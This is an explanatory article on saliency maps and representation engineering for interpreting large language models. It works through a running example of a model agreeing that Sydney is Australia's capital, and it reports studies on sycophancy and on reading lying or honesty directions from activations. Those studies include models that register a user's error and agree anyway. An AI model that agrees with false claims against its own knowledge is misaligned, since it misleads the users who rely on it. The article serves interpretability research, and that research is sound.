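# Representation engineering and saliency maps as interpretability tools for large language models

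## What the two methods claim to show

Saliency maps and representation engineering are two kinds of methods for studying how a large language model, a neural network trained to predict what comes next in a text, arrives at its output. A saliency method scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to one output, and a saliency map displays those scores, often as shading over the words. Researchers using representation engineering look for patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany a concept such as truth or deception, and they alter those patterns to change what the model does. Saliency maps date from the early 2010s, when researchers used them on networks that classify images. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) described the newer approach as a field of its own.

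One exchange can illustrate what each method is for. A user writes, "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Is that right?" The model answers yes, although the capital is Canberra.

Researchers call this kind of agreement sycophancy, and it is common. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven mid-sized models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a wrong opinion from the user ("I believe the right answer is B"). The models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of that agreement is probably due to ignorance, since a model that lacks the relevant fact has little basis for rejecting the user's opinion. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) therefore reserves the strict sense of sycophancy for agreement with a false claim that contradicts the model's own knowledge, and it tests only facts that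 a model gets right when asked directly. The text of the Sydney answer can't settle whether it is sycophantic in this strict sense, because that depends on something inside the model.

### From tokens to an answer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. The model splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and all later computation is done on numbers.

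Each token position has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer of the model reads from that list and adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$. The attention term carries information between positions. A layer has several attention heads, and each head weighs the current position and the earlier ones, gathers a weighted mix of what it finds there, and writes the result into the current position. Anything about "Sydney" that reaches the end of the user's message gets there by this route. The feed-forward term then transforms each position separately. The list of numbers at one layer for one token is an activation,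 and activations are the raw material of representation engineering.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. If "Yes" has a logit of 5 and "No" a logit of 3, the gap is 2, so "Yes" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "No". This gap is a convenient proxy for the whole Sydney answer, so explaining the answer means explaining why the gap is positive.

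### Gradients and directions

Many saliency methods start from the gradient, which measures how fast an output changes when an input number changes slightly. If raising one number in the embedding of "think" by 0.01 raises the Yes-over-No gap by 0.03, the gradient for that number is 3. An embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the method has to combine their gradients into one saliency score per token. Gradients describe sensitivity to tiny changes around the actual input. Some saliency methods instead delete a whole word, which is a larger change, and record how much the output changes.

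Representation engineering rests on a different object, the direction: a line in the space of activations along which a concept is said to vary. The clearest illustration comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave models from the LLaMA-2 family simple statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", half of the work being to keep the statements short and unambiguous, and recorded the activations. One of their ways to find a direction is to average the activations for true statements, average those for false ones, and subtract:

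$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

To score a new activation $h$, multiply it by $\theta$ number by number and add up the products.

In an invented example where each activation has only two numbers, true statements average (2, 5) and false ones average (4, 1). The direction from false to true is then (−2, 4). The true average scores 16 along this direction and the false average scores −4, so the halfway mark is 6. A new statement with the activation (4, 2) scores 0, which is on the false side. Adding half the direction, (−1, 2), changes the activation to (3, 4), which scores 10 and is on the true side. The same direction is used first to read a property and then to shift it, and the rest of the model computes from the altered numbers.

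Knowing what such a line represents is harder than drawing it. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, Marks and Tegmark found that the line separating true from false city statements lay, at one layer, roughly at right angles to the line for the same statements with "not" inserted. They suggest that a line may track something that merely accompanies truth in the training examples, such as the close association between "Beijing" and "China". Sydney and Australia are also closely associated, so a line of that kind could score the user's false claim about Sydney as true.

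The two methods also differ in scope. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern how the model works in general. A saliency map is a local explanation. Users of representation engineering derive a direction from many prompts and then apply it to a single prompt, assuming that it means the same thing there.

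### Three claims about one answer

Researchers use saliency methods to ask which of the user's words moved the answer towards yes. They use representation reading, which estimates from activations whether a concept or process is present, to ask whether the model internally represented the claim about Sydney as false. They use representation control, which changes the activations directly or trains the model so that they change, to ask whether altering that representation changes the answer. Success at each supports a stronger claim than success at the one before.

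The weakest claim is that an input affected the output. In the Sydney prompt, "I think" is a good candidate for such an input. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed with wrong opinions more often when the prompt put them in the first person ("I believe") than in the third ("They believe"). By contrast, a user's stated expertise, from beginner to professor, shifted the agreement rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Findings like these show which words have influence, but not what the model computed from them.

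A stronger claim is that a state is present, meaning that something in the activations marks the model's answer as false. Such a state would distinguish an error from something closer to lying. Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids asserting false statements, and honest if it asserts what it believes. The Sydney answer is untruthful either way, but it is dishonest only if the model internally represents it as wrong. Yet Zou and colleagues also write that reading by itself gives evidence only of a correlation between an activation pattern and a concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains this limit using the example of a model refusing a request. If a researcher can predict refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer. It does not follow that the layer computes refusal, because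 an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal.

The strongest claim is that an internal state caused the behaviour, and testing it requires an intervention. Zou and colleagues call for several kinds: stimulating or suppressing the pattern, removing it to see whether performance drops, and then restoring it to see whether performance returns. In their own paper, they rely mainly on correlation and on stimulating or suppressing the pattern. Joshi and colleagues point out that even a clean result shows only that this edit changes the behaviour under the tested conditions, which is less than finding *the* mechanism. Explaining why the model said yes to a particular user is harder still, because it depends on what would have happened in that one case under different conditions. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without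 controlled supervision. That may be a little severe for language models, since a researcher can rerun them on the same prompt as often as needed, but it remains uncertain whether the edit altered only the intended state.

In practice, a representation can be present in a model without causing the behaviour it corresponds to. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that Genadi and colleagues could separate sycophantic from other activations with a straight line in several parts of a model, but could steer the behaviour only through a small subset of attention heads. The paper itself found no usable direction in two small models for giving way under a user's pushback.

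The most direct evidence on the Sydney case, however, suggests that the model registers the user's error and agrees anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) opens with this example and offers two explanations. Under "blind agreement", the model does not distinguish the user's error from a true statement. Under "registered-but-overridden", it detects the error with the same components it uses for any false statement, but later components still produce agreement. In twelve openly available models, Pandey found that many of the attention heads that respond most to false statements are also among those that respond most to a user's wrong opinion. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts went from 69% to 70%.

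That is good evidence that these heads help the small model resist a user, but weaker evidence about what the model knows. If it judges facts just as well without the heads, their signal cannot be its only internal sign of falsehood. In the largest models, switching off the heads no longer showed that they were necessary, and Pandey relies on other interventions there. Wang and colleagues converted activations at intermediate layers of Llama 3.1 8B into provisional answers and found that a strong preference for the correct answer never formed when the prompt included the user's opinion. The two findings are compatible, since a model might register "Sydney" as wrong without ever favouring "Canberra", but they would explain rather differently why the model agreed with the user.

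### Faithful and plausible

Suppose a saliency map of the user's message shades "Sydney", "capital" and "Australia" darkest. Most people would find that sensible, because those are the words a person would look at, but the shading may have nothing to do with how the model produced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

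A saliency map that helps users isn't necessarily accurate. For example, a system could shade random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when the system shaded content words, and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps would show which words influenced the model's answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They propose treating a map as a claim that certain words mattered more than others, which researchers can test by erasing the words. They also expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness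 instead of classing methods as faithful or unfaithful. The same points apply to representation engineering. A readout labelled "dishonesty" that rises as the model agrees about Sydney is highly plausible, but the researcher supplied the label, and its plausibility does not show that the readout is faithful.

### The case for the newer method

When Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, they mentioned saliency maps mainly to explain why they took a different approach. They cited several studies that cast doubt on the maps' reliability and added that highlighting parts of the input gives limited insight into a network's internal representations.

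Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote that paper, later made the case at greater length with Laura Hiscott in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). They mainly criticize the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into neurons and circuits. They argue that a language model is a complex system, like the weather, and that nobody forecasts weather by following molecules. A model's weights can fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out almost everything, including the unusual cases where risks often arise. They list saliency maps among the methods that raised hopes and then disappointed, because a study found that the maps barely changed after researchers set layers of the network to random values. The copy on the publisher's site, AI Frontiers (2025), illustrates the point with Guided Backpropagation, one of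 many saliency techniques.

Representation engineering starts from patterns across many neurons rather than from individual components. Its proponents note that models often keep much of their behaviour after losing entire layers, which suggests that overall organisation matters more than any single part. They also point out that researchers have used the method to make models more honest, remove dangerous knowledge and strengthen resistance to attack.

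The argument is strong, particularly against the hope of a complete description, but the article holds the two methods to different standards. It rejects saliency maps for failing a test of faithfulness and recommends representation engineering for being useful. It reports no test in which researchers scrambled a network and checked whether a "truth" direction still turned up. The point about compression also applies to representation engineering, since a single direction labelled "honesty" is about as compressed as an account of a model can get. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly reply that they want control and can do without a full explanation, but they would then be giving up on explaining why the model agreed about Sydney. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, takes a similar approach, recommending that researchers try simple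 methods such as steering and probing first and judge them on measurable tasks.

Some also doubt that the method is new. *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, a response to a popular account of the 2023 paper, argues that the paper does not show that its method adds much to linear probes, the small classifiers that researchers had long trained to predict a property from activations. It still considers the framing and the empirical method useful. If the objection is right, representation engineering may share the known weaknesses of probes. Hendrycks and Hiscott leave open whether it has passed tests comparable to those that some saliency maps failed.

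Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Mathematical results limit what a score or a direction can mean. In null tests, researchers run a method where there is nothing to find, and in deletion tests they remove the words or features that a method ranks highest. Other experiments use cases with known answers, or change a model's activations and record what it does next. Studies have also tested whether explanations help people, and developers have used these methods in safety assessments of their most advanced models.

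## How saliency scores are computed for a language model

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to score the parts of an input by their effect on one number the model computes, such as the Yes-over-No gap for the Sydney prompt. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace the differences between these methods to five choices: what it means for part of the input to be absent, which reference input to compare against, which path to follow from the reference to the actual input, which altered inputs count as close to the original, and which quantity to pass backwards through the network. They argue that every method makes some of these choices, whether or not it states them, and that a score has no meaning apart from them.

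### Small changes and removals

The simplest scores use the gradient at the actual input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, credit the idea to work by Simonyan and colleagues on image classifiers in 2013. Gradient size takes the list of gradients for token $i$'s embedding $e_i$, squares the entries, adds them up and takes the square root:

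$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

where $F$ is the number to explain. A high score means that a slight change to the token's embedding would change $F$ a lot. The score has no sign, so it can't show whether the token favours "Yes" or "No".

Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each entry of the embedding by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the products:

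$$s_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}$$

For example, a token with the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 3) has a gradient size of about 3.04, which may well put it near the top of the map. Its gradient times input is 1 − 3 = −2, so by this measure it counts against "Yes". This product is exactly what the token contributes in a linear model, but only an estimate in a neural network. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as an estimate of the change in output if the input went to zero, assuming that the slope at the actual input stays the same all the way.

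Leaving the token out replaces the estimate with a measurement:

$$s_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

The researcher runs the model again without token $i$ and records how far the output falls. This takes an extra run for every token, so the computing time adds up. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports timings for several methods on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Computing gradient size took 0.63 seconds per review, while Value Zeroing, which blanks out token representations and reruns the model many times, took about 45 seconds.

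The researcher also has to choose how to remove a token. Deleting "think" from the Sydney prompt leaves "I Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the model's output may change because of the broken grammar rather than the missing word. Some versions of the method replace the token with a neutral marker or a zero vector, and others use a second language model to suggest a natural substitute.

All of these scores can miss an input that plainly matters. Consider the function

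$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Its output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. Let the inputs stand for two sentences in which the user calls Sydney the capital, either of which is enough to win the model's full agreement. The sum is 2, so a slight change to either input leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are 0. Multiplying by the input still gives 0. Removing the first sentence leaves $\min(0 + 1, 1) = 1$, so leaving it out also gives 0, and the same goes for the second sentence. Yet with both sentences gone the output is 0. Shrikumar and colleagues call this problem saturation and illustrate it with a small network that behaves in this way.

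### Sharing out the change from a reference

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting gradients along a whole path instead of at its end. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input $x'$ and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$:

$$s_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

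Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. With the reference (0, 0), the path in the example passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the function equals $\min(2\alpha, 1)$. The gradient for each input is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, and 0 after that. The average gradient along the path is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in each input, 1 − 0, gives each input a score of 0.5.

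The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. This holds in general:

$$\sum_i s_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call the property completeness. If the Yes-over-No gap is 2 for the Sydney prompt and 0.5 for the reference, the scores of all the tokens must add up to 1.5.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and add points if it is inaccurate. Huang and Chan used 16 points to save memory, so the integrated gradients in their comparison may be fairly rough.

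The choice of reference is harder for text than for images, because no sentence represents the absence of input as naturally as a black image does. Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings, which correspond to no word. They justify this by noting that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an embedding of zero should represent a lack of importance. The argument applies less clearly to current transformers, because many of them rescale every activation to a standard size before using it, so shrinking an embedding need not make it matter less.

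The scores can still help find odd patterns that a network has learned. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The phrase "how many" counted towards a numeric answer, as expected, but the name "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer, which the network had presumably learned by accident from its training questions.

Shapley values divide up the same change differently. They come from game theory, where they share a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine the inputs arriving one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

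$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v\big(B_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(B_i^{\pi}\big) \Big]$$

where $\pi$ is one of the $n!$ orders, $B_i^{\pi}$ is the set of inputs that arrive before $i$, and $v$ is the output when only the inputs in a set are present. In the example, whichever sentence comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores for the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a reference of zero. Integrated gradients follows a straight path from the reference to the input. Along this path $x_1$ is always smaller and alone determines the output, so it gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Shapley values instead change the inputs from zero to their actual values one at a time and average over both orders.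 The output rises only when the second input is changed, and each input is second in one of the two orders, so both get 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between these results is somewhat subjective.

Even a prompt of 20 tokens has about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so researchers sample a few of them or use a shortcut. To define $v$, they must also choose what the model receives in place of an absent word. Sarpong and Commey describe three common options: a fixed reference value, an average over many reference values, or an average over the values that the remaining inputs make likely. If "Australia" is absent from "the capital of Australia", a random replacement could be any word, while a likely one would usually be another place. The two averages give the same scores only if the inputs are statistically independent, and the words of a sentence are not.

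In the saturated example, 0 and 0.5 are both correct because the scores measure different things. The gradient is 0 because weakening either sentence slightly would not change the output. The removal score is 0 because the model would still agree if one sentence were missing. Integrated gradients give each sentence 0.5 because they divide the full change in output, from 0 to 1, between two sentences that played identical roles. The zeros don't mean that the user's claims were irrelevant, since removing both would end the agreement. Removing one sentence also wouldn't halve the output, despite its score of 0.5.

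### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation follows the output back through the network's layers. As *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) describes the general idea, the procedure starts with the output value and, at each layer, divides the relevance of every neuron among the neurons that fed into it, keeping the total constant:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell+1)}$$

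In a simple linear layer, each neuron's share of the relevance is proportional to its contribution. If a neuron with a relevance of 3 received 4 from one neuron and 2 from another, those two neurons get relevances of 2 and 1. Where the network applies a function to each number separately, the usual rule passes the relevance back unchanged, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. The resulting relevances show where the output's value came from, given the network's connections.

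Shrikumar and colleagues report that, without adjustments for numerical stability, the original rules are equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor. In the saturated example, the basic rules therefore also give 0 to both inputs. If the network computes the function as $1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, the second term is 0 and the constant 1 receives all the relevance.

Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, instead passes back differences from a reference. In the same network, the second term falls from 1 at the reference to 0, the output rises from 0 to 1, and each input receives a score of 0.5 after a single backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that such methods can depend on irrelevant details. They build two small networks that compute the same function and show that DeepLIFT and a version of relevance propagation score them differently, while integrated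 gradients do not. This is more of a problem for someone who wants to know how the output depends on the input than for someone who wants to know how a particular network computed it.

Transformers pose a special difficulty because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input: the weight on a position and the content at that position. For a product $ab$, gradient times input gives $ab$ to each factor, a total of $2ab$, so the scores no longer add up to the output. A rule that gives each factor half repairs the total. Early versions for transformers applied relevance rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the rules to the rest of the network. *Transformer Is Inherently a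 Causal Learner* (2026) uses a formulation that closely follows it:

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x F$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and the tilde marks a gradient computed with modified rules at the attention layers, the normalisation layers and other nonlinear steps. The method is gradient times input using this modified gradient, and it takes one backward pass.

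### The dispute over attention weights

Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 against reading attention weights as saliency scores. The weights are convenient because the model already computes them, and they are positive, sum to 1 and appear to show which words the model uses. But in the recurrent networks of the time, which process a text word by word and carry a memory forward, a word could influence the output through that memory as well as through attention, so the weights reflected only part of its influence.

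The dispute began in 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. In recurrent networks with attention, they found that the attention weights often correlated poorly with gradient scores and with the effect of leaving words out. They could also often find very different attention weights that produced nearly the same prediction for the same input. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither can be considered the reason for it.

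Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network learns its attention weights together with the rest of the model, so replacing the weights for one input after training does not produce a model that training could have produced. They instead trained complete alternative models to give similar predictions with different attention, then used the resulting weights to guide a simpler network. These weights helped the simpler network less than the original ones did, which suggests that the original weights had captured something real about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how the term is defined. Several plausible explanations can coexist, but a faithful explanation has to meet a higher standard.

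Neither paper settled whether attention explains anything in general, and researchers now treat raw attention as one candidate score to be tested like the others. The weight on a position also doesn't measure what the model takes from it, so a weight of 0.9 on a vector close to zero contributes very little. Huang and Chan froze the attention weights, perturbed only the content of the words, and concluded that some words with high attention have little effect on the output. Many newer methods therefore multiply attention by gradients or trace it through successive layers.

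### Explaining generated text

A classifier produces one label, but a language model produces a token, adds it to its input and repeats, so a researcher has to choose which part of the answer to explain. For the Sydney prompt, the first token may be enough if it is "Yes", but the model could also begin with "That's right" or "Good question". The researcher can instead explain the log-probability of a whole sentence, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. To do this, the researcher holds the original answer fixed, changes the prompt, and measures how much less likely the answer becomes.

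Even for a single token, there is the matter of what it competed with. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a word may raise the logit for "Yes" without making "Yes" any more likely. Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig addressed this in 2022 with contrastive explanations, which explain why the model produced one token rather than another. In the gradient version, the score for token $i$ is

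$$s_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial (z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})}{\partial e_i}$$

where $z$ is a logit. The same subtraction works for gradient size and for leaving words out. Suppose that removing "Is that right?" lowers the logits for "Yes" and "No" by 4 each, because the model no longer expects to answer a question. The phrase scores 4 as an explanation of "Yes" and 0 as an explanation of "Yes" rather than "No". If removing "I think" lowers "Yes" by 1 and raises "No" by 0.5, it scores only 1 on the plain measure but 1.5 on the contrastive one. For sycophancy the contrastive score is clearly the relevant one, though a researcher who contrasts "Yes" with "Maybe" could get a different map again.

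The hardest problem is measuring influence that passes through the model's own words. Suppose the model replies, "Yes, Sydney is the capital of Australia." It writes "Yes" before "Sydney", and that first word may influence the rest of the sentence more than anything in the prompt does. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that for each generated token, common methods score both the prompt tokens and the earlier generated tokens, then discard the scores for the generated tokens and add up the rest. A prompt word that mattered only because it led to "Yes" therefore gets too low a score.

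Their method, called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), keeps the discarded scores. It takes any ordinary saliency method and applies it at each step of generation, to the prompt and to everything the model has written so far. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated token sum to 1. The result is a graph in which arrows run from earlier tokens to later ones, with weights collected in a matrix $A$. Total influence is the sum over all routes:

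$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A$ contains the direct influences, $A^2$ those that pass through one intermediate token, and so on.

In an invented example, the prompt has two sentences and the model writes two. The first generated sentence depends 0.8 on prompt sentence 1 and 0.2 on prompt sentence 2. The second depends 0.1 on prompt sentence 1, 0.3 on prompt sentence 2 and 0.6 on the first generated sentence. If only direct influence on the second generated sentence is counted, prompt sentence 2 looks three times as important as prompt sentence 1. CAGE also counts indirect influence through the first generated sentence, so prompt sentence 1 scores higher, at 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, than prompt sentence 2, at 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

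Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a structured abstraction rather than an interpretation of the model's internal computation. Setting negative scores to zero hides words that made the model's output less likely, which could include some in the Sydney case. Rescaling gives every generated token the same total influence to pass on, whether the prompt determined the token or grammar made it almost inevitable. But Walker and Ewetz report that relaxing these constraints made the explanations less faithful in their tests.

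In one example, they asked a model to list three of five facts and used CAGE to explain only its second and third choices. CAGE gave some credit to the model's first choice. They take this as a sign that the model was keeping track of its choices to avoid repeating itself, but the graph would assign that credit if the later sentences depended on the first for any reason.

Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM, from January 2026, improves the score for a single step instead. It uses the gradient to measure how much each number in an attention layer's output matters to the next token's logit. That output is a weighted mix of content vectors, so each earlier token gets credit for its share:

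$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

Here $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of token $i$'s content vector, $w_c$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to entry $c$ of the attention output, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight on token $i$. The method sums these scores over a chosen number of layers, then combines them across generation steps. It takes about 0.32 seconds per film review, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients.

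Huang and Chan compute the weights $\lambda_i$ by replacing the model's softmax, which tends to concentrate attention on a few tokens, with a gentler scaling. The token most similar to the current position gets 1 and the least similar gets 0. If three tokens have similarities of 10, 8 and 0, the middle one gets about a seventh of the top one's weight under softmax, but four-fifths under the gentler scaling. Huang and Chan want this effect because it brings out tokens that resemble the ones the model attended to and probably carry similar information. However, the map also gives substantial weight to words that received little of the model's attention. In a negative film review, Grad-ELLM highlighted "very little positive", where other methods tended to highlight only "positive". Grad-ELLM's map is certainly more plausible, but the altered weights give some reason to doubt that it is also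 faithful.

Grad-ELLM requires access to the model's gradients and attention, which companies that sell models over the internet do not provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only text. The method trains a small network on many prompts and responses from the closed model to judge whether a prompt and a response belong together. The network gives each pair a number called an energy, which is lower for real pairs than for mismatched ones. Some mismatched pairs combine part of a prompt with part of a response from another conversation, so the network has to learn which sentences go together instead of relying on the closed model's general style.

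A second network, the interpreter, then learns to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen sentence of the response. Its training minimises

$$E(\text{selected}, y) - E(\text{unselected}, y) + \lambda \cdot (\text{amount selected})$$

where $E$ is the energy and $y$ is the chosen response sentence. The selected sentences should fit the response, the leftovers should not, and the last term keeps the selection short. After training, the interpreter needs no further access to the closed model. The two networks together have about 181 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of the models they are meant to explain.

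For responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the energy network ranked the right prompt sentence above a distractor on the same topic in 95.4% of 500 cases. A version that had learned only to recognise the model's overall style did so in 57.2%. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the cases, so the test measures agreement with Gemini about which sentence logically supports which. In a separate comparison with five language models, the interpreter's top choice was among each model's top choices 64% to 75% of the time. Agreement was lowest with GPT-4o mini, which was explaining its own output. Rezaee and colleagues warn that models often make up plausible reasons when asked to explain their answers, which limits how much this agreement can prove.

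They call their method observational rather than causal, which matters for the Sydney prompt. The interpreter would probably link the user's "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia" to the reply "Yes, Sydney is the capital" because the two sentences fit together so well. But they would fit just as well if the model already had the capital wrong and the user's opinion made no difference.

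## How representation reading and control are carried out

Researchers use representation reading to try to tell whether a model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia has learned the wrong fact, or has learned the right one and is agreeing with the user anyway, which a saliency map can't show. They use a direction in the model's activations, which they derive from texts that differ in the concept of interest.

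The approach relies on what Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, call the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode high-level concepts as straight, or nearly straight, directions in activation space. The weak form of the hypothesis covers some concepts, and the strong form covers all of them. They consider the weak form much better supported, so anyone who looks for a sycophancy direction is assuming that sycophancy is one of the concepts encoded this way.

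### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues call their reading procedure linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans. To read a concept such as truthfulness, they first place a question and a candidate answer in a template that opens with "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer" and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". They then record the model's activations just before it would complete the sentence. The template matters. When they gave a model only descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant situations, without a question about happiness, accuracy at telling which situation was better dropped sharply.

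To read the representation of a process such as lying, researchers need the model to be carrying out that process. Zou and colleagues tell the model to "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", write a matching prompt for an honest person, and attach the same statement to both to form a contrast pair. They also cut the statement off after each token in turn, so a ten-token statement yields ten pairs.

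The next step is to record activations at a chosen token, by default the last one in the template. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that attention has by then brought in information from all the earlier text. Zou and colleagues sometimes record them at the concept word instead, such as "truthfulness", which the model splits into three tokens.

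Finally, they pair up the activations, subtract one member of each pair from the other, scale the differences to equal length, and apply principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_i \big( v \cdot (d_i - \bar d) \big)^2$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average difference. The result, $v$, is the reading vector.

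Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the model produces (4, 0) and (4, 2) for two true answers and (1, 0) and (1, 2) for two false ones. Subtracting (1, 2) from (4, 0) gives (3, −2), and subtracting (4, 2) from (1, 0) gives (−3, −2). Both differences have the same length, so they need no scaling. Their average is (0, −2), and subtracting it from each leaves (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which vary only along the first axis. The reading vector is therefore (1, 0) or (−1, 0), since both describe the same line.

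If both pairs had been "true minus false", the differences would have been (3, −2) and (3, 2), with an average of (3, 0). Subtracting that average would have erased the difference between true and false that the researcher was looking for. Random pairing avoids this problem, as does flipping the sign of every other difference, which Zou and colleagues do for processes such as lying. The procedure also doesn't determine which end of the line means "true". Zou and colleagues call it unsupervised because it finds the line without labels, but they use a few labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer.

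They score a new activation by taking its dot product with the reading vector. In the example, the dot product is the activation's first number, and the dividing line is at 2.5, halfway between the true and false groups.

Zou and colleagues report that between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. With so few, the procedure can pick up a superficial feature that happens to vary among the chosen examples, and they report that a small fraction of runs may score well below average as a result.

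### The TruthfulQA result

The best-known early result concerns TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to provoke common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, standard scoring treats the answer the model gives the highest probability as its choice. The three Llama-2 chat models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, averaged 32.3% this way. Zou and colleagues also asked the models to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" and weighted the ratings by their probabilities, which raised the average to 47.2%. Reading activations averaged between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on which examples they used to find the direction. They tried examples from another benchmark, a few examples written by a Llama-2 model, and the six sample questions that accompany TruthfulQA.

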